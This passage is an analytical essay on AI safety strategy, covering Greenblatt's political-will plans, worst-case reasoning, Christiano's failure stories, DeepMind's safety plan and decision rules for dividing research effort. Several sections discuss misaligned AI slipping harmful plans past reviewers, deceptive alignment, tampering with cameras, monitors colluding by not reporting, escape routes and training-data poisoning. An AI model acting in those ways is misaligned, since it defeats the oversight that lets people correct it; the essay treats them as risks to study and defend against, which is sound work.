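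Critics reply that hardly anyone has estimates precise enough for the logarithm to matter. A more serious problem is that people care about avoiding a catastrophe, and doubling the odds of success prevents far more expected harm when the chance of success starts at 80% than when it starts at 1%. Someone choosing between two projects for the same scenario can use either log-odds or probability, since both give the same ranking. Someone choosing between scenarios, or between AI safety and another cause, has to convert to probability. Otherwise she will value doubling the odds in a nearly hopeless scenario as much as doubling them in one with a 50% chance of success.

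Even the agreement between optimist and pessimist depends on the logistic curve. Gan's policy halves the hazard at any starting risk, but it cuts the odds of catastrophe nearly threefold when that risk is 75% and only about twofold when it is 25%.

### Greenblatt's plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to political will rather than technical difficulty. His plans differ mainly in who is prepared to act and how much time that allows for safety work. Plan A requires strong international cooperation and provides about ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading AI company uses its lead over competitors, two to nine months, to make its models safe enough to take over the remaining work. Plan D is for a company with almost no institutional commitment, where a small internal team does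 what it can with limited computing power. In Plan E, almost nobody is trying, and the priority is to create more political will.

Greenblatt estimates the risk that AI takes over at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He recommends concentrating on Plans C and D, after weighing how likely each level of political will is and how much risk would remain, rather than choosing only the plan with the best outcome or the scenario with the greatest danger.

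The logistic argument helps explain why Plan A isn't Greenblatt's main target for technical work. Even perfect research could lower the risk there by at most seven points. The slope is nearly three times as steep under Plan E (75% risk) as under Plan A (7%), but *k* is likely to be very low when no one inside the companies will act on the research. Under Plans C and D, the danger is still considerable and someone is able to use a good result, so Greenblatt stresses the role of AI companies' staff and leaders.

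People can also change which plan comes about, which the three-scenario example leaves out. By Greenblatt's estimates, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would cut the overall risk by 0.68 points. If, for illustration, Plan E had a 20% chance of occurring, technical work would have to lower its risk from 75% to below 72% to match that. A persuasive case for government action could therefore reduce risk more than a substantial research advance, if it changed what governments did.

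Smaller increases in political will may also be valuable if they provide more time. Gan interprets a judgement by the AI Futures Project as meaning that a 12-month pause at the start of the dangerous period would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Twelve months is the shortest lead in Plan B and only a few months longer than the longest lead in Plan C. The reduction is an assumption in Gan's model, not a finding, but if it is even roughly right, a company's decision to use its lead for safety matters a great deal.

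Greenblatt has since co-written the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which describes a Plan A case. This is consistent with his advice to concentrate on Plans C and D, because most of the scenario's potential value lies in making Plan A more likely, and one document takes few people away from work inside the companies. It also prepares for a sudden rise in political will, when governments might be ready to act before anyone had worked out what they should do.

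## When should researchers assume the worst, and when good luck?

Leverage gives people a reason to plan for a scenario worse than the one they expect, but only if they think success is more likely than not. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris describes five other reasons to assume the worst. People often confuse them because they all lead to the same advice, but different evidence would refute each one.

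### Adversaries and bad draws

Assuming the worst makes most sense against an opponent. Suppose ten clever people check every action that a misaligned AI proposes. Shlegeris expects the AI to find a harmful action that they miss. Even if only a tiny share of possible actions would be disastrous, the AI is searching for exactly those. If one plan in a thousand is harmful and the reviewers catch 99% of harmful plans, a plan picked at random will be harmful and get past them once in 100,000 times, but an AI that can predict what the reviewers will miss can get a harmful plan past them every time.

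Computer security specialists face opponents like this, and Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers should learn to think like the best of these specialists. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), the companion to his dialogue about trading drones, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. It distinguishes two skills. Someone with ordinary paranoia imagines attacks and blocks each one, while someone with a security mindset also guards against mistakes in their own assumptions. Faced with the misaligned AI, the first person might hire an eleventh reviewer. The second would ask why anyone believes reviewers can recognise a harmful plan, and look for a design that doesn't depend on their doing so.

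Shlegeris would give up this reason if nothing were selecting for harmful actions, if no harmful actions were available, or if they were too hard for an adversary to find. Real adversaries have limits. He gives less weight than Yudkowsky does to the scenario in which an AI becomes superintelligent during training and uses unknown physics to escape from an isolated computer. He thinks it would probably just wait for its developers to connect it to the internet. Researchers can also measure an adversary's abilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes control evaluations, in which testers train or prompt a model to attempt a harmless stand-in for real harm and see how far it gets. The result is weaker evidence about more capable models than about the one tested.

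The training process, stochastic gradient descent, is not an adversary, though Shlegeris writes that he treated it as one until a few days before his post. It may still produce a dangerous model if most of the models it could arrive at are dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues had argued that training has more ways to reach deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to get through training, than to reach genuine alignment. But if half of the models that training might find were aligned, there would be about a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. Because a dangerous model can't hurt anyone if training never produces it, the risk depends on how common such models are, not on whether any exist.

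Suppose training is equally likely to end in any of 1,000 models, and ten of them would deceive their makers and pass every test. A technique that rules out nine of the ten cuts the risk from 1% to about 0.1%. Suppose instead that a finished model is misaligned and can escape in ten ways. A patch that closes nine of them achieves almost nothing, because the model will use the tenth. A researcher who confuses these situations may reject a useful training technique because it isn't perfect, or trust a patch that is nearly worthless.

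Evidence that training seldom produces deceptive models would defeat this second reason, but only if deceivers are also rare among the models that pass the tests. Suppose 1% of training runs produce a deceiver that passes, 50% produce an honest model that passes, and the rest fail. A company that retrains until a model passes will end up with a deceiver about 2% of the time. If only 1% of runs produced an honest model that passes, the company would end up with a deceiver half the time, even though the process doesn't favour deceivers.

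### Solving the hardest version

Shlegeris's third reason comes from cryptography, where a solution to the hardest version of a problem also covers the easier ones. Cryptographers who can't defeat a constant eavesdropper have at least learned that they must stop the eavesdropping some other way. Shlegeris sees the same reasoning in research on relaxed adversarial training, a proposed way to train a model not to misbehave even in situations that nobody can construct in advance. Researchers assume they have no tools for interpreting the model. They expect to have some, but want an alternative in case those tools prove inadequate.

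The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has taken this approach furthest. He looks for a training method for which he can't think of any plausible story that ends in "egregious misalignment", his term for an AI strategically deceiving people and resisting correction. The method must also be competitive, so that developers lose little performance by using it. He proposes a method, tries to tell a story about how it fails, and uses the failure to design the next one.

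One of Christiano's starting points is an AI that watches the world through cameras. It predicts what the cameras would show after each possible plan, and chooses the plan whose predicted video people like best. This fails if the AI understands the world better than the people do, because it may find a way to tamper with the cameras and show them false video that they like. He then considers adding AI assistants to point out what people have missed. But the AI may have learned how the world works from an enormous amount of video, and there may be no way to split that learning process into pieces that an assistant could check.

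His next proposal is to search only for models of the world that people can understand. He then imagines an AI that simulates the world atom by atom. Such a model could predict the video without containing any of the higher-level facts about people or cameras that its supervisors need. This story contradicts itself, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes that same computer. But a version with a less detailed simulation avoids the contradiction, so he goes back to improving the proposal.

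Much of the appeal of assuming the worst is speed, since inventing a failure story is often quicker than training a model and studying its behaviour. The results also depend less on guesses about what future AI will look like. In 2021 Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. If every method failed, he hoped the stories would share something that explained why the worst case is so hard. He also thought there was about an even chance that theory would produce no big insights and only experiments would matter, so he wanted the field to work on both.

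This reason for working on the hardest version would fail if that version were proved insoluble, or if the solution were so expensive that no developer adopted it. A subtler weakness is that somebody has to judge which stories are plausible. Nobody can write down every detail of a story about a future AI for others to check, the way a computer scientist can write down every connection in a network on which an algorithm runs slowly.

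The method also tests whether a bad outcome is possible, not how often it would happen. That is the right test for someone seeking a guarantee, but a company that must train a model next year needs to know which available method fails least often, and that might be one Christiano has rejected. He thought the camera story was likely to happen eventually, but far from certain.

### Long lists and hopeful planners

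Shlegeris calls preventing many individually unlikely failures "Murphyjitsu". For example, a terrorist might join the team that labels an AI's training data and poison the data. Shlegeris doesn't expect this, but thinks there may be 100 equally plausible dangers. If each independently had a 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 63%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it would be 10%.

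Even at the higher figure, removing a single danger only lowers the total from 63.4% to 63.0%. Careful checks on training data help more, because they also catch careless contractors and hacked suppliers. The argument is much weaker if the dangers tend to occur together or if few of them would be catastrophic. The list may also be too long. Critics of the computer security industry complain that experts have a strong incentive to add to such lists, because people soon forget a warning about an attack that never mattered.

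The last reason, which Shlegeris credits to Greenblatt, is that people are generally too optimistic about their plans. This justifies a correction about as large as their past errors, which is rarely the same as assuming the worst. A team whose projects usually take 50% longer than forecast should allow 18 months for a project forecast to take 12. It shouldn't assume the project will never finish, or add the extra six months again if the forecast already includes them. A record of accurate forecasts would remove this reason.

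### Schneier's objection

The expert in Yudkowsky's dialogue treats the security specialist Bruce Schneier as the model of a security mindset. Yet Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, attacks the habit of imagining the worst possible outcome and acting as if it were certain. Risk Management Magazine's *Nightmare Scenario* (2012) illustrates his point with a remark Dick Cheney, then US vice president, apparently made in November 2001. Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping Al Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as though it were a certainty, which gives the danger a hundred times its proper weight.

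Schneier first objects that worst-case thinking ignores the downsides of acting. It also forces anyone who proposes something to prove that disaster is impossible, and it favours what people can imagine over what they know. Its most serious flaw for decision-making is that it can support either side. A nuclear power station might melt down, but without it a country might run short of electricity and fall into anarchy. Similarly, an AI company that builds a more powerful model might cause a catastrophe, but if it stops, a less careful rival might cause one instead. If the worst outcome of both choices is extinction, comparing only the worst outcomes (a rule known as maximin) can't settle the matter, so the company has to estimate how likely extinction is under each choice.

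This is compatible with a security mindset. An engineer can assume an expert burglar when designing a lock and still ask whether the contents of the room are worth the price of the lock. Schneier's objection applies most strongly to someone who also assumes an expert burglar when deciding what to buy. It also applies, to some extent, to researchers choosing which dangers to study.

His complaint about the burden of proof is less convincing when a mistake would be irreversible. For most risks, Shah and colleagues recommend releasing technology in stages, watching for problems and fixing them. But nobody can learn by trial and error from a disaster that does lasting damage to humanity. They give the example of the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by calculation. Demanding an answer before the first test was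 reasonable because the calculation took little effort and an error could have killed everyone. It would have been less reasonable if the answer had taken decades and the delay had created serious dangers.

### Playing to your outs

If the most likely future is hopeless, safety work may matter only in futures where something goes better than expected. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022) compares people who expect failure to someone losing at Magic: The Gathering, a card game. A player's "outs" are the cards that could still win her the game. When she is far behind, limiting her losses will almost always fail, so she should identify her outs and play as if she will draw one. If one of the 40 cards left in her deck would win, this gives her a 2.5% chance on the next draw, while cautious play may give her none.

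Ladish offered an alternative to "dying with dignity", Yudkowsky's 2022 phrase for how to behave when humanity is very likely doomed. Yudkowsky measured dignity in log-odds of survival, so that people could take pride in useful work without fooling themselves about how small the chance was. Ladish thought the two attitudes led to the same strategy, but he found Yudkowsky's phrase demotivating. It made him think of a terminally ill patient accepting death, whereas a card player keeps trying to win until the game is over.

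Readers pointed out that researchers, unlike a card player who knows what is in her deck, don't know what could still make AI safe, so by betting everything on one possibility they may ruin others they haven't noticed. For instance, a campaigner who believes that only delay can help might smear an AI company and lose the trust of staff who would have helped her later. Ladish replied that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. That is only mildly reassuring, since doing damage is much easier than solving alignment. Another reader noted that things might go well simply because the danger is smaller than it looks, in which case ordinary sensible work is better than a gamble.

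Ladish himself had warned against staking everything on one unlikely scheme, and he thought people might need to spend most of their time looking for outs. But he defended working on one part of a plan that needs several unlikely things to go right, provided that part is necessary for avoiding extinction.

### The price of convenient assumptions

Near the end of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky objects to relying on luck. An investor in a drone company has heard a lot of bad news, and she proposes to assume it is all false because she can't win if it is true. An expert replies that he can just about imagine someone doing this once in a lifetime, but that if she does it whenever winning starts to look unlikely, she will soon be planning for a world that almost certainly isn't real.

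A planner might assume that AI progress will be gradual, that models will keep reasoning in language people can read, that rival companies will cooperate, and that one more alignment technique will be enough. If each assumption has an independent 50% chance of being true, there is only about a 6% chance that all four are, and a plan that needs them all is useless otherwise.

In 2022 Yudkowsky added that such a planner can't use the luck that does arrive. In the example, all of the assumptions hold in 6% of cases and exactly three hold in 25%, so a plan that could work with any three would succeed in 31%. He expected that if humanity survived, it would be because people had faced how bad their position was, kept working on it, and so were ready when something unexpectedly went well. He also thought that desperate schemes usually do harm, partly because they take resources from this more realistic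 work.

The chance that several assumptions all hold depends on how they are related. If the first of four assumptions has a 50% chance of holding and each of the others is 80% likely once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 26%. If all four follow from slow AI progress, making them is little different from assuming slow progress alone. Researchers also lose nothing by making an assumption that every route to success requires. For example, they can plan for AI to arrive later if no one could do anything useful about an AI that arrived tomorrow.

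In practice, it is difficult to tell a necessary assumption from a convenient one. A workshop organiser tested this on three junior alignment researchers, one at a time, using the puzzle game Baba Is You. Players normally learn its rules by moving things around, but these players had to write out a complete solution first and say how likely each step was to work. Each decided that the level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and then judged that assumption likely. When it proved false, they did the same with another. They made nine such predictions, nearly all at about 70%, and all were wrong.

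If these estimates had been independent and accurate, the odds against nine failures would have been tens of thousands to one. But three people don't provide nine independent results, and the organiser had no comparison group. A later group that included more experienced and more pessimistic people did better. One solved the level at the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate of their chances. A third gave each of three attempts about a 50% chance and was shaken by how unexpected the mistakes were.

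Believing an assumption because a plan needs it is more reasonable in a puzzle game than elsewhere. Players know that a solution exists, so if only one assumption allows a solution, it must be true. The players in this exercise wrongly thought they had ruled out everything else. Alignment researchers can make the same mistake, and they don't know whether their problem has a solution. Designers make such puzzles counterintuitive, so the failure rate in the game is weak evidence about the rate in research. The exercise is best treated as a clear example of people turning "my plan needs this" into "this is probably true".

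### Google DeepMind's plan

Convenient assumptions can also build up in a careful plan. Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, calls a plan depth-first if it is a series of steps that each depend on some condition, so that one false condition can ruin the whole plan. His example is the approach that Shah and colleagues published for Google DeepMind, which he considered the best plan from any leading AI company.

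He identified eight conditions. AI must improve at a fairly predictable pace, and there must be time to develop safeguards after new abilities appear. Someone must know which abilities are dangerous, and tests must be able to detect them. The other four conditions concern bootstrapping, which means using one AI to help align the next. The helper must be aligned, easy to catch if it isn't, or safe to use anyway. It must not be an existential threat itself. Google must spend enough of its computing power on alignment instead of something more profitable, and an AI short of superintelligence must be able to solve the problem. If each condition had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight would hold would be only about 43%.

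Shah and colleagues assume that AI abilities won't jump suddenly for a given increase in computing power, data and research effort. They don't assume a steady pace over time, and they explicitly allow for very fast progress by the calendar. This makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder, because people might have little time to respond. They propose using AI to speed up safety research as well.

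Dickens also overstates the role of bootstrapping. Shah and colleagues treat automated alignment research as a way to go faster, not as their main aim. Their approach covers AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They discuss bootstrapping in relation to superintelligence, whose new risks they leave to future research, so those four conditions mostly apply to a later plan that nobody has written yet. They are stricter than Dickens, though, in holding that bootstrapping requires an aligned helper, because a misaligned one could sabotage research that people can't easily check.

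Not every false assumption would be fatal, either. Shah and colleagues assume that current methods of building AI will keep producing progress. If progress stalls, their work becomes less relevant, but the danger also becomes less pressing. If a different kind of AI replaces the current one, they would have to rethink their approach from the beginning, and Dickens's list doesn't include that risk.

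*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends preparing actions that depend on different conditions. One action works if condition A holds, another needs B but not A, and a third needs only C. If each condition has an independent 50% chance of holding, a plan that needs all three succeeds 12.5% of the time, and a plan that works if at least one holds succeeds 87.5% of the time. The real advantage would be smaller, because each action gets only part of the budget and the conditions may fail together. Some dangers may also have no backup plan. One reader asked what plan could cope with an AI that became vastly superhuman within a 16-hour training run, without warning.

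Dickens recognises that the DeepMind approach already has some breadth. The company tries to train an aligned model, and also monitors and restricts it in case training fails. If each defence had an independent 30% chance of failing, both would fail only 9% of the time. But the defences are unlikely to be fully independent, because the monitoring models could also be misaligned and deliberately fail to report what they detect.

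Google DeepMind has since added alternatives. According to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), its safety team relies heavily on reading models' written reasoning. If that stops being possible, the team expects to turn next to AI control, for which it has published a plan. It has also begun working on the alignment of current Gemini models, partly in case the next few models start to drive AI research themselves. It used to avoid this work because current models seemed a poor guide to future dangers. The work depends on current models being similar enough to those successors. The team is also studying how weaker supervisors can oversee much stronger AI, which would still be useful if the successors turn out to be very different.

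## How should a field spread its people when the odds are disputed?

Calculating leverage requires a probability for each scenario, but safety researchers disagree widely about those probabilities. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation that all sound reasonable but can recommend very different divisions of effort.

### Four rules and one example

Imagine a field with two research programmes. Programme A yields up to 60 units of benefit if alignment is hard and nothing if it is easy. Programme B yields up to 20 units if alignment is easy and nothing if it is hard. Each programme's benefit is proportional to its share of the field's effort, so putting half the field on A yields 30 units if alignment is hard.

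Maximin, a rule associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, selects the division whose worst outcome is least bad. If A's share is *a*, the field gets 60*a* in the hard scenario and 20(1 − *a*) in the easy one. Moving people to A raises the first figure and lowers the second, so the worst outcome is least bad when the two are equal. This happens when A's share is 25%, and the field then gets 15 units in either scenario. A has three times the potential of the other programme but receives a third as much effort, because it needs fewer people to reach the same yield.

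Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, instead minimizes the largest possible regret. Regret is the gap between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded in the scenario that occurs. In the hard scenario, the best choice is to put everyone on A, so the regret is 60(1 − *a*). In the easy scenario, it is 20*a*. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens when 75% of people work on A.

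The Hurwicz rule scores each division by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. Putting everyone on A yields 60 at best and zero at worst, while putting 25% on A yields 15 either way. With a weight of 0.2 on the best outcome, putting everyone on A scores 12, which is below 15. With a weight of 0.3, it scores 18, which is above 15. The recommended share on A jumps from 25% to 100% as the weight passes 0.25, and no weight makes a share in between the single best choice.

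Maximising expected value means putting everyone on A if the chance of the hard scenario is above 25%, and everyone on B if it is below.

| Rule | A's share | Yield if hard | Yield if easy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 25% | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| Minimax regret | 75% | 45 | 5 | 15 |
| Hurwicz, weight on best outcome below 0.25 | 25% | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| Hurwicz, weight above 0.25 | 100% | 60 | 0 | 20 |
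| Expected value, chance of "hard" below 25% | 0% | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Expected value, chance above 25% | 100% | 60 | 0 | 20 |

Telling a field to be cautious therefore doesn't tell it how to divide its people. Maximin and minimax regret are both cautious rules, but maximin guards against ending up with little and minimax regret against missing a lot, and here they recommend opposite divisions. Choosing between them doesn't avoid the argument about probabilities either. The 75% division has a higher expected yield than the 25% division exactly when the chance of the hard scenario is above 25%, and the field couldn't agree on whether it is.

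Some disputes about the odds don't change the best allocation, though. If researchers' estimates of the hard scenario range from 30% to 60%, expected value favours A on every estimate. If they range from 10% to 50%, the field can apply minimax regret to expected yields. Someone who estimates 50% thinks the field loses 20(1 − *a*) by not putting everyone on A, and someone who estimates 10% thinks it loses 12*a* by not putting everyone on B. Putting 62.5% of people on A makes these losses equal, at 7.5 units each. Because this compromise uses researchers' estimates, it is usually a better starting point than a rule that ignores them.

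### Manski's case for splitting

The economist Charles Manski has done the most to develop minimax regret as an argument for diversifying. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, Manski (2009) imagines a fatal disease, "x-pox", that infects a whole community. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency can give everyone the same treatment, so that everyone lives or everyone dies, or it can give each treatment to half the community and be certain of saving half. The community can diversify even though no single patient can, and the same is true of a field and its researchers.

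Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy in the x-pox case. The argument for splitting is much stronger if people fall ill in two waves. The agency can then give each treatment to half of the first wave, learn which one works, and save everyone in the second.

His general result concerns a choice between a familiar option, whose benefit *W* is known, and a new one, whose benefit lies somewhere between a lower bound *L* and an upper bound *U*. If the new option turns out as well as it could, the regret is *U* − *W* for everyone who didn't get it. If it turns out as badly as it could, the regret is *W* − *L* for everyone who did. Balancing the two means giving the new option to this share of people:

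(*U* − *W*) / (*U* − *L*)

Whenever *W* lies strictly between the bounds, the share is more than zero and less than one.

In Manski's example, a school district knows that its pupils complete 2.7 years of high school on average. It is considering a summer preparatory programme, but knows only that the average under the programme would be between 0 and 4 years. The formula assigns 32.5% of pupils to the programme. After a year, 90% of them have completed the first grade of high school, which narrows the range to 0.9–3.9 years and raises the share for the next group to 40%. As more results arrive, the share rises to 50%, 70% and finally 100%. Maximin would have assigned no one, because the programme's worst case is worse than the present arrangement, and the district would never have found out that the programme worked.

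Manski (2008) notes in *Adaptive partial policy innovation* that large fixed costs can remove the reason to split, as can ethical objections to treating similar people differently. Ethical objections hardly apply to assigning researchers, but fixed costs do. If programme B produced nothing with less than half the field's effort, the 75% division would waste the effort of everyone on B, and it would be better to move them to A.

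Splitting also requires that each option's effects stay separate. Manski points out that governments could tax some emitters and not others, but every emitter affects the whole planet's climate. Releasing a dangerous model is similar, since its effects could reach everyone.

Whether to split effort also depends on whether more data could settle the question. According to *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023), minimax regret usually selects a single option when enough data would reveal which is better. Squaring the regret, so that large mistakes count disproportionately, leads to a split between the options instead. When even unlimited data would leave the question open, minimax regret without squaring may or may not split. AI safety often looks like this last case, because tests on today's models can't fully settle how a much more capable one will behave.

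Even where its conditions hold, minimax regret doesn't use probabilities that people agree on. If everyone put the chance of the hard scenario at 1%, the rule would still give A 75% of the effort, for an expected yield of 5.4 units, compared with 19.8 if all of it went to B. The result also depends heavily on the bounds, which may be as disputed as the odds. If A could yield 180 units instead of 60, A's share would rise to 90% under minimax regret and fall to 10% under maximin.

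Minimax regret's recommendation can even depend on an option that nobody takes. Suppose someone proposes a programme C, which would yield up to 60 units if alignment is easy but do 200 units of harm if it is hard. Minimax regret assigns no one to C, but C's availability cuts A's share from 75% to 25%, because the field now compares its results in the easy scenario with the 60 units it could have had. A field shouldn't move half its people because of a reckless proposal it has already rejected.

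A simpler rule is to divide effort evenly. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, a forum summary of work by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal, argues that an even split comes close to maximising the lowest expected value when all the options are highly and similarly uncertain. That condition fails in the two-programme example, where one programme could yield three times as much as the other. It may hold for a funder that has no way to rank ten speculative agendas.

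### When everyone agrees which method is better

A field can have reason to split its people even when they agree on which approach is more promising. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) describes chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more promising, so every chemist uses it, and they are "still working on the problem".

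In the simplest version of Kitcher's model, *n* chemists using a method have this chance of finding the answer:

*p*(1 − e^(−*kn*))

Here *p* is the chance of success with unlimited staff, and *k* is how quickly extra people bring the method close to that chance. Suppose there are 100 chemists, *k* is 0.1 for both methods, and *p* is 60% for crystallography and 30% for model-building. The first chemist to use crystallography adds 5.7 percentage points to the chance of success, the twentieth adds 0.9, and the hundredth adds almost nothing. The first to build models adds 2.9 points, slightly more than an eighth crystallographer would, so the first seven chemists should use crystallography and the eighth should build models.

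With *N* chemists in total, the best number for the more promising method is

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two ceilings. For these figures the formula gives 53 or 54. A 53–47 division has an 89% chance of success, compared with 60% if everyone uses crystallography. The less promising method deserves nearly half the chemists because both methods are close to their ceilings by then. In a smaller field, or one where the two methods differed more, everyone should use the better one.

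The size of the gain depends on Kitcher's simplifying assumption that the two methods can't both succeed. If they succeeded or failed independently, the same division would have a 72% chance of success. If they tended to fail for the same reason, the gain would be smaller still. Splitting researchers between two alignment agendas that both rely on reading a model's written reasoning is therefore a poor way to diversify.

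One of Kitcher's historical examples is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysical calculations seemed to show that no force could move continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on the theory. Kitcher thinks science was better off for it, even if the choice was unreasonable for du Toit himself. The example shows that a stubborn minority can be useful, but not how often, because historians remember the minorities that turned out to be right.

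When researchers are choosing between rival theories rather than methods, urgency counts against dividing them. Kitcher supposes that one of two theories is true, with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂. If everyone works on the more likely theory, the field gains *u*₁ if that theory is true and loses *u*₁ if it is false. If it divides its people, it may settle which theory is true, for a smaller gain *u*₂. Dividing is better if

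*p u*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂) *u*₁

where *p* is the chance that the true theory overcomes its present difficulties when properly staffed. With *u*₁ at 100, *u*₂ at 60 and *p* at 50%, the field should divide if the probabilities are 60% and 40%, but not if they are 70% and 30%. A field with little time, for which acting on the right theory now is worth far more than settling the matter later, should tolerate less division than one with decades.

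### Who joins the less promising method?

Chemists who only want to use the best method will all choose crystallography. Kitcher suggests that the field may do better if they are ambitious instead. Suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be that person. If all 100 chemists use crystallography, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. The first to switch to model building has a 2.9% chance. Chemists keep switching until about 68 use crystallography and 32 build models, close to the two-to-one ratio of the ceilings. The chance that someone finds the structure is then 88.7%, only 0.7 percentage points below the best possible.

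Science has a similar arrangement, the priority rule, which gives credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens explains the rule as a way of dividing researchers among programmes to benefit society. It works especially well when a second success would add little, as when two teams solve the same structure.

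AI safety fits Kitcher's account only partly. It fits in that a second working method may add little once everyone can use the first. But Kitcher also assumes that people can recognise a correct answer, and a method that appears to align a model may only have taught it to pass tests, so the credit could go to the wrong team. Research for hard scenarios may also go unrewarded if success means that no disaster occurs, since there may be no visible event to give a prize for.

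The incentive can also fail when a method needs a critical mass. Kitcher's second version of the model uses an S-shaped curve, on which the first few people achieve very little. If the ceilings stay the same and each method needs 30 people to reach its own, a chemist who leaves a crowded crystallography field by herself cuts her chance of the prize from 0.6% to 0.1%, so nobody leaves. If eight leave together, each has a slightly better chance than before, and others have a reason to follow. Kitcher concludes that laboratory directors who can move a whole team may make a field more flexible, though they could just as easily move it in the wrong direction.

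An ambitious researcher also has to know how crowded each method is. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, tested this assumption by simulating 500 scientists and two equally valuable projects, the harder of which needed more people. Each scientist joined the project where she would add most, based on the colleagues she could see. When everyone could see everyone, the simulation reproduced the good divisions that Kitcher and Strevens predicted. When each scientist could see only a little over a third of the others, most chose the easier project. When they could see fewer than about an eighth, nobody worked on the harder one. Hundreds of scientists each saw only a few people on the easier project and wrongly concluded that it had room for them.

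In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens later examined how the credit system can go wrong. Romero argues in *Novelty vs. Replicability* (2017) that rewarding only the first result discourages people from checking it. This matters for safety research, where a false reassurance may be worse than no result. Competition for credit can spread researchers more widely than a shared judgement about the best method would, but it can't be relied on to attract people to necessary, unglamorous work.

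### Disagreeing for long enough

Unlike Kitcher's chemists, real researchers don't know in advance how promising each method is, and they learn about a method mainly from people who use it. If everyone abandons a good method after some bad early results, nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake.

This happened with stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study by the gastroenterologist Palmer found no bacteria living in human stomachs, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. Palmer had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea three decades later, and eventually won a Nobel Prize for it.

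The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied the problem with computer simulations. In a typical one, each scientist chooses between a method that works 50% of the time and another that works 50.1% of the time, without knowing which is better. She uses whichever she currently thinks is better, then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. Zollman varied the connections. In a "cycle", each scientist hears from two neighbours. In a "wheel", one central scientist also exchanges results with everyone. In a "complete" network, everyone hears from everyone.

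The complete network reached agreement fastest but was the most likely to agree on the worse method, because a run of unlucky results reached everyone at once. The cycle was the slowest and most reliable. Strong initial beliefs gave a similar benefit in well-connected groups, because people didn't give up on a method so quickly. But when scientists were both stubborn and poorly connected, they often failed to agree. Zollman concluded that a field benefits from transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough to test the alternatives and then ends.

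In later simulations, poor communication helped only when the methods were hard to tell apart, the field was small, and each round produced little data. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's simulations at least 10,000 times for each of many settings. With ten scientists, the cycle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better method worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original 50.1%, the cycle was right 100% of the time and the complete network 99.12%, but the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

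Parts of AI safety may meet those conditions, since few people work on some agendas and early results provide little evidence about which would work on a highly capable model. But withholding results would be a poor response to a lack of evidence. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better ones, such as having some people continue to explore the less popular method, or requiring more data before the field abandons it. They also found that transient diversity was needed in all the models they discussed, so that conclusion is much more reliable than the one about communication.

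Philosophers still dispute how far such models justify dividing labour. In *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) criticised a different model, by Weisberg and Muldoon, in which scientists search for good approaches. They argued that seeking novel approaches isn't necessarily the best strategy, and that the model hadn't shown that dividing labour helps a field gain knowledge. Their criticism weakens the advice to be different for its own sake, but it doesn't affect Kitcher's arithmetic, which depends on crowding rather than novelty.

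The scientists in Muldoon and Weisberg's model did badly because they knew too little about who was working on what, while those in Zollman's did badly because they knew too much about each other's early findings. A field can act on both results by publishing its staffing freely and being slow to abandon an agenda after one disappointing paper.

### Choosing by skill and filling gaps

A researcher often knows more about her own abilities than about the difficulty of alignment. In the two-programme example, someone equally good at both should join A if she puts the chance of the hard scenario above 25%. That threshold rises to 40% if she would be twice as productive on B, and falls to 14% if she would be twice as productive on A. In a field where everyone puts the chance at 30%, people with a strong aptitude for B should still work on B, so the field will divide to some extent even though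 everyone agrees on the odds.

Skill should count for less when one programme is crowded. If 60 of Kitcher's chemists use crystallography and 40 build models, an extra person adds nearly four times as much by building models as by using crystallography. She should build models unless she is about four times better at crystallography. If the division is already close to the best one, she can do what she is good at. To tell which situation she is in, she needs to know roughly how many people work on each agenda. Surveys like Arb Research's can help with this, even though their figures are rough.

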